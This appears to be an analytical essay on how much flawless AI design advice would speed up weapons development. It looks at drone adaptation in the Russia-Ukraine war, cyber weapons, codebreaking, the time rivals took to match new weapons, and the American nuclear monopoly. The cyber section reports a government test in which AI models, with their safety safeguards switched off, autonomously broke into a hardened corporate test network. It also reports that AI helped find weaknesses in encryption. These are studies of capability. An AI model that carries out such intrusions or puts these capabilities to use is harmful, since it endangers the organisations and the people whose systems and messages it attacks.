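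The claim that Russia adapts in weeks looks too strong given these dates. The best evidence for it is a Geran that had its satellite receiver installed on 8 October 2025 and was shot down by Ukraine on 15 October. That shows how quickly a finished drone can reach the front, but not how long engineers took to design the receiver. A single modification may take weeks, but the three in the table took between five months and two and a half years to spread.

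Russia added the jet engine in response to better Ukrainian defences, which came to include interceptor drones. These are small, fast drones that destroy other drones more cheaply than missiles can. By early 2026, Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, according to Just Security. Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 95–98% of propeller Shaheds that winter.

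Russia first put a Chinese jet engine into the old airframe, which doubled the drone's top speed to about 480 km/h. But the airframe was too weak for the forces at that speed, so Russia had to redesign it. The stronger Geran-4 and Geran-5 appeared in 2026, and Ukrainian intelligence reported in August that Russia had stopped making the earlier jet model.

Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 2,800 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*. Mobile gun crews had about six seconds to engage a jet drone, compared with a minute for an older one. Ukraine could stop up to 95% of the older drones but only about 60% of the jet drones.

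Ukraine had working prototypes of interceptors for Russia's jet-powered Shaheds fairly soon, but needed time to make enough of them. By 29 August it had field-tested four interceptors, and its defence minister wanted thousands (Culverwell, 2026, *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds*). In September a new model moved towards mass production after its first kills (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). Manufacturers said that building enough interceptors and training their pilots could take up to six months (Hürriyet Daily News, *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses*). President Zelensky expected about 400 of one model by the end of October (NV, 2026, *Ukraine to build about 400 units of new model by end of October*).

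Ukraine stopped 77% of Russia's jet drones in one week of late November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). So Ukraine had a working counter within about two months of the July surge and a much more effective defence after four or five months. The new interceptors don't account for all of this success, because F-16 and Mirage fighters also hunted the drones (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*).

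The jet drone lost much of its advantage over the propeller model between the summer and late November. It went from being about eight times as likely to get through (40% against 5%) to about 2.6 times as likely (23% against 9%).

But Russia launched more jet drones, so about as many got through as before, even though Ukraine's defences had improved a great deal. In August Russia launched about 630 a week, and at a 60% interception rate about 250 would have got through. In the November week Ukraine failed to shoot down 255, which implies that Russia launched about 1,100.

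### Production and parts

Ukrainian output grew from about 5,000 drones made by seven companies in 2022 to 4.5 million FPV drones made by more than 500 companies in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The totals are not directly comparable, because the second counts only FPV drones.

| Year | Ukrainian production |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 drones |
| 2025 | 4.5 million FPV drones |
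| 2026, July estimate | 6–7 million FPV drones |
| 2026, November estimate | 8–9 million FPV drones |

The July estimate comes from Zakharchenko (2026), in *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*, and the November one from RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. Zelensky said in July that Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. The 10 million probably includes other types. Long-range drones are a small part of the total, at about 300 a day in August, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

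Russian output is harder to establish. Just Security says Ukraine makes six to nine times as many drones per person of working age as Russia. Russia has four or five times as many people, so Ukraine's total would be about 1.2 to 2.3 times Russia's. If that ratio held in 2025, Russia made very roughly 2 to 4 million drones that year. Launches are a better guide to its production of jet drones. Ukraine intercepted 1,935 jet drones in September, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). At a 60% interception rate, Russia would have launched about 3,200. The late November rate would amount to about 4,700 a month.

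Money seems to limit Ukrainian production more than design does. In June 2026 a deputy defence minister said the industry could make 20 million drones a year if allies paid for them, according to *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn). The United States, by contrast, has plenty of money and has already copied the Shahed, but fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones ordered under one Pentagon programme had shipped. That programme was only just starting, so deliveries may soon improve.

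Both sides also depend on China. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, but by 2025 the share had fallen to about 38%. Most of the fibre Ukraine used still came from China in spring 2025. Russia's jet drones have Chinese engines, and many Gerans carry Chinese antennas, radios and cameras.

Winding the fibre is fairly easy. A Ukrainian manufacturer estimates that 25 people with 20 machines could make 5,000 spools a month. To fit fibre to a tenth of its 2025 output of FPV drones, Ukraine would need 450,000 spools a year, which eight such workshops could wind. But the workshops would first need a supply of 4.5 million kilometres of fibre, at 10 kilometres per spool.

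An oracle could help by designing around missing parts. A Russian factory has already done this, adapting the Geran to use either of two Chinese engines and replacing an eight-layer Iranian circuit board with a simpler Russian one. Shortages of motors, batteries and chips would be harder to design around, because every electric drone needs them. A better design can also increase demand for the parts that limit production, as with fibre-optic drones, which need stronger motors and bigger batteries to carry their spools.

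### What flawless designs would add

Fewer failed variants would probably save the most design time. Suppose a new variant takes one week to design and three to build and try in combat, and one in three works. Engineers who try variants one after another will need 12 weeks on average to find one that works. If the factory then needs 12 weeks to make enough of them, the cycle takes 24 weeks. An oracle that instantly produced a working design would cut this to 15 weeks (3 to build and try it, and 12 to manufacture it), making the cycle 1.6 times faster.

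The real gain would be smaller, because many teams try ideas at the same time. More than 25 Ukrainian teams were working on fibre-optic drones in January 2025. Failed variants are also cheap. Russia probably spent little on the Starlink satellite terminal that it apparently tried on a Geran drone in September 2024 and did not adopt.

Predicting the enemy's next countermeasure could help more. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, argues that Ukraine has to keep up with current technologies and also forecast which ones will work in future. An oracle might have advised Russia in 2024 to strengthen the airframe before mass-producing jets, or advised Ukraine to build fast interceptors before the surge of July 2026.

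The enemy chooses its response after seeing the weapon. If Russia had fitted 16-element antennas in 2023, Ukraine might have spent less on jammers and built interceptor drones earlier. Even flawless design advice doesn't include knowledge of decisions the enemy has yet to make, so a drone that is perfect against current defences can perform poorly against those built in response to it.

The time available before the enemy responds also limits how much a good design can achieve. Suppose output rises steadily from zero to 10,000 drones a month over six months. The first drones go straight to the front, and the enemy has a counter four months later. By then the factory has made

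10,000 × 4² / (2 × 6) ≈ 13,300 drones.

Finishing the design a month earlier would not change this number, because the enemy would also see the drone a month earlier. Reaching full output in three months instead of six would raise it to

10,000 × (4 − 3/2) = 25,000 drones.

Another option is to store the first two months of output before using any. The factory would then have made 30,000 drones by the time the counter arrived. But more people could die at the front during the delay, and the enemy might learn of the drone anyway. Culverwell cites an adviser to Zelensky who says Russia launches its jet drones directly from the factory instead of storing them. Ukraine had also seen the first jet Shaheds in January 2024, two and a half years before they came in large numbers.

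Faster design would help more if the replacement were ready when the countermeasure arrived. If each design works for three months and its replacement takes five, the attacker has an effective drone 60% of the time. Saving two weeks of design would raise that to 67%, and saving two months would raise it to 100%, if the factory could switch as quickly.

Pilots also have to learn each new model. One Ukrainian team received its first fibre-optic drones in late winter 2025 but still flew mostly ordinary ones that spring. Its commander said the team was testing drones from several manufacturers and had no simple way of working with them. An oracle could have helped choose a model and write the training course, but the team would still have needed enough drones to practise on.

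A hardware advantage is also easy to lose, because every drone that crashes behind enemy lines gives the enemy a sample. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* says each side can copy hardware within weeks, a much shorter time than the follower lag for major weapons. Both sides encrypt their software, so better guidance software might give a longer lead than a better airframe.

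### Whether fast changes win ground

Horowitz and colleagues make a good case that innovation has helped Ukraine. They report that drones cause 75–85% of casualties in the front-line zone, and they credit drones with much of Ukraine's recovery in early 2026, when it retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres, or 0.03% of the country) in five days. Horowitz and colleagues call these gains small and argue mainly that drones let Ukraine defend itself more sustainably against a larger enemy.

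The article's evidence from the Black Sea is stronger. Ukraine's explosive drone boats helped drive the Russian fleet from Sevastopol and then attacked it at Novorossiysk, hundreds of nautical miles from Ukraine. This made it easier for Ukraine to export grain. The article wrongly credits a drone boat with sinking the cruiser Moskva in 2022. Ukraine sank the ship with missiles, but the error doesn't affect the evidence from the fleet's later retreat.

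On land, drones may make it harder for either army to advance. Re: Russia, a site that analyses Russian politics, describes a dead zone up to 20 kilometres wide in which neither army can gather a large force without being seen and attacked. If so, a better drone could widen the zone without helping its owner cross it. But holding ground matters a great deal to the defender, so small territorial gains are a poor measure of what drones have done for Ukraine.

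It's less clear that Ukraine's lead in innovation will last. The defence analyst Valentyn Badrak argues that Russia has been reducing Ukraine's advantage in long-range drones by copying them and producing more, according to razomua.media's *Why Ukraine's Advantage in Long-Range Drones Is Melting Away*. Russia can also sometimes innovate first, as it did with fibre-optic drones. But its army has had trouble turning drone attacks into larger advances. Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist, said in RUSI's *Is the Russian Military Adapting Effectively to the Drone Age?* (2026) that Russian soldiers lack the training to carry out complicated manoeuvres with other forces. Russia would still need to train them even if it had better drones.

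## Cyber weapons and codebreaking

Superhuman design advice should save much more of the schedule for cyber weapons and codebreaking than for an engine or a bomb, because the design is nearly the whole product. A cyber weapon is a program that breaks into a computer system to steal information or stop the system working. Anyone with one copy can make a thousand more for almost nothing, whereas a factory still has to build a drone, even though Ukrainian engineers can improve one with new software alone. Codebreaking is similar to cyber weapons, since a better way to read encrypted messages is a series of mathematical steps for a computer to follow.

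Suppose a team takes 20 weeks to find a weakness in a rival's network and write a program that exploits it, then one week to use the program. An oracle that supplied a working program on the first day would cut the project from 21 weeks to one, making it 21 times faster. By comparison, a perfect plan in 1939 would have made the Manhattan Project at most about four times faster.

### The Zero Energy test

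In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network, called Zero Energy. The network imitates one at a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI had spent five months building it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger security than an earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in.

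Each model started on a computer with network access but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received only that objective.

| Model | Test network | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
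| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, the best result had been on The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish that attack and that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the much harder network only seven months later, in mid-November.

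Twelve successes in a row would have only about a 5% chance if the true success rate were 78%, so GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly reliable against this one network. Results were more mixed when the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

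AISI's test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models helping with attacks. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to signs of an intruder. Some Windows protections were off because they worked badly in the simulation, and a setup error gave the models easier access than AISI had intended. The network also had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

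The lack of active defenders probably matters most, because defenders who notice an intruder can disconnect the affected computers. If they had a 5% chance of noticing each hour, an attack lasting 42.6 hours would have an 11% chance of finishing unnoticed, and one lasting 15.4 hours a 45% chance. A faster model would therefore be more dangerous even if it found the same weaknesses, unless its speed made it easier to notice.

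The models also did more than give design advice. They acted on the network themselves, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. An oracle would need people to run those experiments and report the results, which would take longer than 15 hours. If the attackers could build an accurate copy of the target network, they could do most of this work before the attack.

### From an algorithm to a usable attack

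Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, and a large enough one could solve some of these problems. The mathematician Peter Shor published the design for such an attack in 1994, but more than thirty years later, nobody is known to have built a quantum computer large enough to use it against the keys that protect real messages.

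To prepare for such a machine, the US standards agency NIST adopted new encryption standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on these problems, found with help from its unreleased Claude models.

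*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Against the smallest versions of the standards, the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. A trillion computers that each performed a trillion operations a second for the age of the universe would complete only about 2¹³⁸ operations.

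The result still matters to mathematicians because the number of steps the new attack needs grows more slowly as the lattices get larger. But an attack can be better in theory and useless in practice. Suppose, for example, that for a lattice of size n, the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(20 log₂ n).

| Size n | Old attack (steps) | New attack (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
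| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |

The new attack outperforms the older one only at sizes where neither is feasible. The real standards keep the size n at 256 and get extra security by adding more components of that size. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it isn't clear that the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Anthropic also found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthen the case for lattices with less internal structure.

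A second set of discoveries may be more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, are keeping their methods secret and say there is no immediate threat to the public. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the government's warning that week to the lattice papers, but the companies say the weaknesses they found are unrelated.

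Outsiders can't check how close these weaknesses are to a usable attack. The government has not named the affected systems, and the experts who know are apparently sworn to secrecy (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The companies had expected to replace their encryption several years from now but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, which is some evidence that they take the problem seriously.

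### Answers that are cheap to check

Codebreaking suits AI because answers are quick to check, so an AI can make a huge number of wrong guesses and keep the one that works. For example, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check in a few seconds that 83 × 97 is right.

Generous and colleagues estimated how much AI would change the cost of research. They imagined six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers. That idea would cost $1.44 million in salaries alone. They estimated that an AI system could generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, $1.44 million would pay for 4.8 million attempts. The AI would be the better investment even if each attempt were only a millionth as likely to succeed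 as the mathematicians' idea.

This calculation works only if the attempts differ enough from each other, because repeating the same mistake a million times yields little more information than making it once. Testing an algorithm is also harder than testing an answer, because a method that quickly factors 30-digit numbers may take longer than the age of the universe on the 617-digit numbers in common use. Still, within thirteen months of the paper, two companies had found weaknesses in working encryption, which is roughly the kind of breakthrough the paper warned about.

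The paper's other examples of problems with easily checked solutions are less convincing. They include shaped charges (explosives that focus their force in one direction) and new ways to detect submarines. A computer can easily check a shaped charge only if its simulation is accurate. Otherwise, someone has to set one off. A new way to detect submarines would need trials at sea, and a fighter engine that has to last 4,000 hours is even harder to check.

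Breaking into a computer is closer to codebreaking, because attackers can tell whether they have gained control. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that defenders rarely get such a clear signal. A quiet week might mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. Defenders also have to experiment on systems that people are using, so a bad fix can shut down the company it was supposed to protect.

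### Installing the fixes

Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses too, and software companies now produce fixes quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

Fixes help only once people install them. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but none exploited a new weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers got into systems whose owners had neglected basic security. Designing fixes faster would have made little difference to those victims.

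Replacing encryption takes much longer than an ordinary software update. Engineers must first find everywhere an organisation uses the old methods, including in equipment that nobody can update. The new standards give complete, public instructions, much as design advice would, but the deadlines for adopting them extend to the end of the decade.

| Organisation | Change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security agencies | New purchases must resist quantum computers | 1 January 2027 |
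| Anthropic and OpenAI | Replace encryption in their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Replace encryption in its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal government | Complete the replacement | 2030 (previously 2035) |

The first deadline covers only new purchases, and some military equipment stays in service for decades. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class will serve until late in the century. The submarines' encryption will probably need replacing several times. CIRG recommends combining encryption methods that depend on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace one method without rebuilding the rest.

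Replacing encryption also doesn't protect messages that a rival has already recorded. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. If an agency sends its last message under the old encryption in 2030 and needs it to stay secret for ten years, a rival has until 2040 to break it. A codebreaking method that needs a future quantum computer could therefore still expose messages sent today.

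### Limits on military value

A cyber weapon can't do anything until the attacker reaches the target. The models in AISI's test began with a connection to the network, but the computers that control an air-defence battery may have no connection to the internet, so a spy or a compromised supplier might have to carry the program in. If arranging that took 30 weeks in the earlier example, and had to happen before the other work could start because nobody knew what software the target used, the project would take 51 weeks without an oracle and 31 with one. The oracle would then make the project 1.6 times faster instead of 21 times faster.

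Using a cyber weapon can also reveal it. Defenders can study the attack, as Ukrainian engineers study crashed Russian drones, then find and fix the weakness it exploited. If they repaired half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, fewer than 2% would still be vulnerable six months after the first attack. But if a fifth of the computers were too old to update and the rest were repaired at the same rate, about 21% would remain open to the same attack.

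Most damage from a cyber attack is also temporary, unless the attacker makes machinery destroy itself. If technicians can restore an air-defence network in three days, the attacker has three days to send aircraft through the gap. The aircraft and bombs must be ready beforehand, so a state that used an oracle to get a cyber weapon early might still have to wait for its factories to build them. An attack that disabled most of an enemy's forces at once would be far more valuable. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) treats such a strike as a possible "wonder weapon".

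A rival may also get similar tools before long. In 2025, AI models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and AISI later found a smaller gap. AISI warned that this didn't show whether downloadable models would match the recent jump in ability as quickly. The gap is also a poor measure of what a rival government could do with its own unreleased models.

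Codebreaking can stay useful for longer than an attack that causes visible damage, because the victim may never notice it. During the Second World War, Britain restricted the use of decoded German messages so that Germany would not realise its ciphers were broken. The US government faced a similar choice about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported. If the weaknesses can be turned into a practical attack, keeping quiet would have let American spies exploit them for longer, but it would also have left American systems exposed to any rival that found them. The government publicly urged a faster change of encryption to protect its own systems, which also gave its rivals a reason to change theirs.

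## How long rivals took to match new weapons

A codebreaking method can stay secret for years, but a state that openly uses a new weapon shows its rivals that the weapon works. In most of the famous cases since 1906, a rival demonstrated its own version less than three years later. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, and people still argue about whether the United States could have dominated the world in that time. The United States had very few bombs for most of those years, partly because it chose not to build more.

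### Lags from first demonstration to first match

Bostrom put the gaps in six Cold War races at 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for the satellite, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for the missile with several separately aimed warheads. The table covers five of these races and adds earlier and later weapons, using the standard historical dates.

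| Technology | First demonstration | First match by a rival | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 |
| Poison gas (chlorine) in battle | Germany, April 1915 | Britain, September 1915 | 5 |
| Tank in battle | Britain, September 1916 | Germany, March 1918 | 18 |
| Fission bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
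| Thermonuclear test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 37 |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range test | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Multiple warheads in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |
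| Stealth aircraft, first flight | United States, June 1981 | China, January 2011 | 355 |
| Armed drone strike | United States, October 2001 | Unclear | – |

What counts as a match isn't always obvious. In the missile race, the Soviet Union was first to test a missile at full range, but the United States was first to put one into service. Bostrom's one-month gap in human spaceflight is the time between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth and an American flight that went up and came straight back down. An American first orbited the Earth ten months after Gagarin.

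The median lag across the nine technologies with dates is 34 months if the Soviet thermonuclear bomb of 1955 counts as the match, and 18 months if the 1953 bomb does. The 1953 bomb produced some of its energy by fusion, but only the 1955 bomb produced most of its energy that way.

There is no figure for how long rivals took to match armed drones because the public record is too poor. Pakistan announced a strike by its own drone in September 2015, 14 years after the first American drone strike. But until 2022 Israel barred its press from reporting that it had armed drones, so other countries may also have had them earlier than outsiders knew.

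The table covers only nine cases, all of them famous, often because two powerful states were racing each other. It omits weapons that rivals chose not to copy. Aircraft carriers, for example, have no obvious match date because most navies preferred to counter them with submarines and missiles.

The dates also mark a first test or first use, which can come well before a country has a usable force. Germany counts as having matched the tank in March 1918, but it built only about twenty tanks during the war, while Britain and France built thousands. The American thermonuclear device of 1952 was too big for any aircraft to carry. Dating the fission bomb by each country's first drop from an aircraft, instead of its first test, lengthens the Soviet lag from 49 months to 74.

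### Why some lags were short and others long

The shortest lags mostly occurred when both sides were already close to finishing. The United States had announced a satellite programme in 1955, more than two years before the Soviet launch. The four months between the first Soviet and American satellites therefore do not show how long an American team would have needed to build a satellite if it had started after seeing the Soviet one.

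If design advice had let the Soviet Union launch two years earlier, the American programme would have been much further from completion, and the gap could have been as long as 28 months. The Americans would probably have shortened it by hurrying. Even so, the historical lags may understate the lead that an oracle could give a state whose rivals lacked one.

Simple weapons are also quick to match. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, and the first attackers released it from cylinders and let the wind carry it. Britain already had a chemical industry, so it was able to match the weapon in five months.

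Proof that a weapon works can persuade a rival to fund its own, as Hiroshima persuaded Stalin. Espionage can help the rival avoid mistakes, although it probably saved the Soviet bomb project only one or two years. Rivals sometimes match an advance without either. British government codebreakers discovered two of the main methods of modern encryption in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics independently published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

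Rivals take longer to match a weapon that needs scarce materials. A shortage of uranium, for example, delayed the Soviet bomb. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion begun by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, one commenter argues that refining nuclear material was the main obstacle to building a bomb. Another thinks that after 1945 any country with a hundred good engineers could have built one. This is doubtful for a country without refining plants, and the second commenter concedes that enrichment needs unusual equipment.

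Lack of interest can cause a long lag too. By Bostrom's dates, China tested a thermonuclear bomb in 1967, a year before France, but did not have multiple-warhead missiles until 2007, 22 years after France. China's engineers were clearly capable of difficult weapons work, so the delay probably had as much to do with priorities as with skill.

Rivals were slow to match American stealth aircraft for several reasons. The Gillis attribute China's slow progress to the complexity of modern weapons. But the J-20 entered service in 2017, about twenty years after its programme began, so part of the 30-year lag had passed before China started around 1997. Better design advice could not have shortened that part. The United States had also kept its first stealth aircraft secret until 1988, and the Soviet Union, the rival most likely to respond, collapsed three years later.

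### Horowitz's theory of how weapons spread

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later disputed the Gillis' argument about imitation, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some military innovations spread and others do not. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, two things matter most once a state knows enough about an innovation: how much money it takes to adopt, and how much the armed forces must change their organisation to use it.

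Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Even a crude bomb is extremely powerful, and a state can pay for its programme over many years, whereas a half-built battleship is useless. Horowitz expects the cost of a first bomb to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience. Many states that could afford a bomb have instead relied on an alliance with the United States.

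Carrier warfare requires both money and reorganisation. A navy must learn to launch, recover and direct aircraft at sea, and to protect the ship while it does so. Horowitz found that after the Second World War, carrier technology spread further than the ability to fight with carriers.

Suicide bombing is cheap, but it requires a group to change how it recruits and operates. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum, object that Horowitz used a group's age to measure its ability to change, and say that its size would be a better guide. Measuring that ability is also a problem for armed forces. If an analyst judges a navy flexible only after it has adopted carriers, no case could disprove the theory.

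The battleship case shows that an early lead can also hurt the leader. HMS Dreadnought made older battleships much less valuable, and Britain had more of them than anyone. Germany lost less and, though inferior at first, was able to narrow the gap. A state that used an oracle to produce a revolutionary ship might similarly help a rival with modern shipyards and an old fleet.

Design advice would remove neither of Horowitz's two obstacles, because a navy would still need money for the ship and years of practice with its aircraft. If Horowitz is right, states would still differ greatly in which weapons they could use, even if all had the same flawless designs.

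### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the other estimates come from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by NRDC, an American environmental group.

| Year | Bombs, official figure | Bombs, NRDC estimate | Official total yield (kilotons of TNT) |
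|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4,190 |

NRDC's estimates are up to three times the official figures, perhaps because the two sources count parts or unfinished bombs differently. Both show a small stockpile until 1948 and rapid growth afterwards. Even the official figures may overstate how many bombs were ready to use. In early 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

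Few Americans knew at the time how many nuclear bombs the United States had. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew, although he had written the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control.

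The stockpile was small partly because nobody had decided to build a large one. According to a military paper of September 1945, the country had no approved programme for producing bombs. Factories built seven in 1946 and only four in 1947, then 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949.

Better designs contributed to the later growth. In the spring of 1948 the United States tested a new type of core that gave 75% more explosive power from the same amount of nuclear material. In March 1949 factories began making the first bomb designed for mass production. An oracle could have provided both designs in 1945, and they would have been especially useful then because nuclear material was scarce.

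The bombs also had to reach their targets, and without intercontinental missiles the United States depended on B-29s and, from 1948, the larger B-36. Both were slow compared with the new jet fighters. Several commenters on Christiano's post doubt that many bombers would have got through. One replies that the Soviet Union had needed Allied aircraft to defend itself against Germany. That argument is weaker for 1948 than for 1945, because the Soviet Union had since acquired its own jet fighters.

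### War plans and the case for striking first

An early American war plan, Pincher, would have used Britain as the main base for atomic attacks on Soviet industry. It listed the Moscow and Caucasus regions as the most critical, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. But it had no detailed list of targets, because American intelligence knew too little about the Soviet Union to make one.

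A later plan, Trojan, called for attacking 70 target areas in about 30 days. The official 1948 stockpile of 50 bombs was too small to cover them all, even if every bomb had reached its target. With the 1949 stockpile of 170, about 41% of the bombs would have had to get through to hit each area once.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, asked a committee how much damage such an attack would do. The committee's report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949), concluded that the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Air Force, Army and Navy each had two officers on the committee, and an Air Force general led it, so the conclusion is hard to dismiss as an attempt by the other services to take money from the bombers.

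Some people wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the military, thought a war was inevitable and would be far more destructive once both sides had nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening war to make Stalin accept international control of nuclear technology.

The argument for preventive war depends on how likely a later nuclear war was. Suppose a first strike would have killed 10 million people and a later nuclear war 200 million. The strike would have saved lives on average only if the later war had more than a 5% chance of happening (10/200) and the strike reliably prevented it. Nobody in the 1940s could estimate that chance well, and a strike that left the Soviet Union able to rebuild might only have delayed the war.

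The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war was widespread but that leaders were often cryptic about it, because Americans strongly held the ideal of never striking first. Official policy avoided the question. The National Security Council's 1948 draft *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* argued that it would be unwise to require or forbid the use of any weapon in advance. In August 1950, the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech arguing for a war to secure peace, and the government disowned it.

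There were practical objections as well. The Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe, and atomic attacks on Soviet cities would not have stopped it immediately. American planners also didn't know where the Soviet nuclear plants were. Some leaders saw no hurry because they shared General Groves's belief that a Soviet bomb was far off.

President Truman expected the American nuclear monopoly to bring a great political advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. But Stalin saw the attack on Hiroshima as aimed at the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its bombs once an international agency controlled uranium and nuclear technology. No great power could have vetoed punishments for breaking the rules, and the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted, so Stalin refused.

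### How abrupt nuclear weapons were

The atomic bomb was an abrupt advance in physical terms, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives and there is nothing in between. But Christiano suggests that its effect on the balance of power was more gradual. By this account, the bomb took about four years to develop and another four to substantially overtake ordinary explosives.

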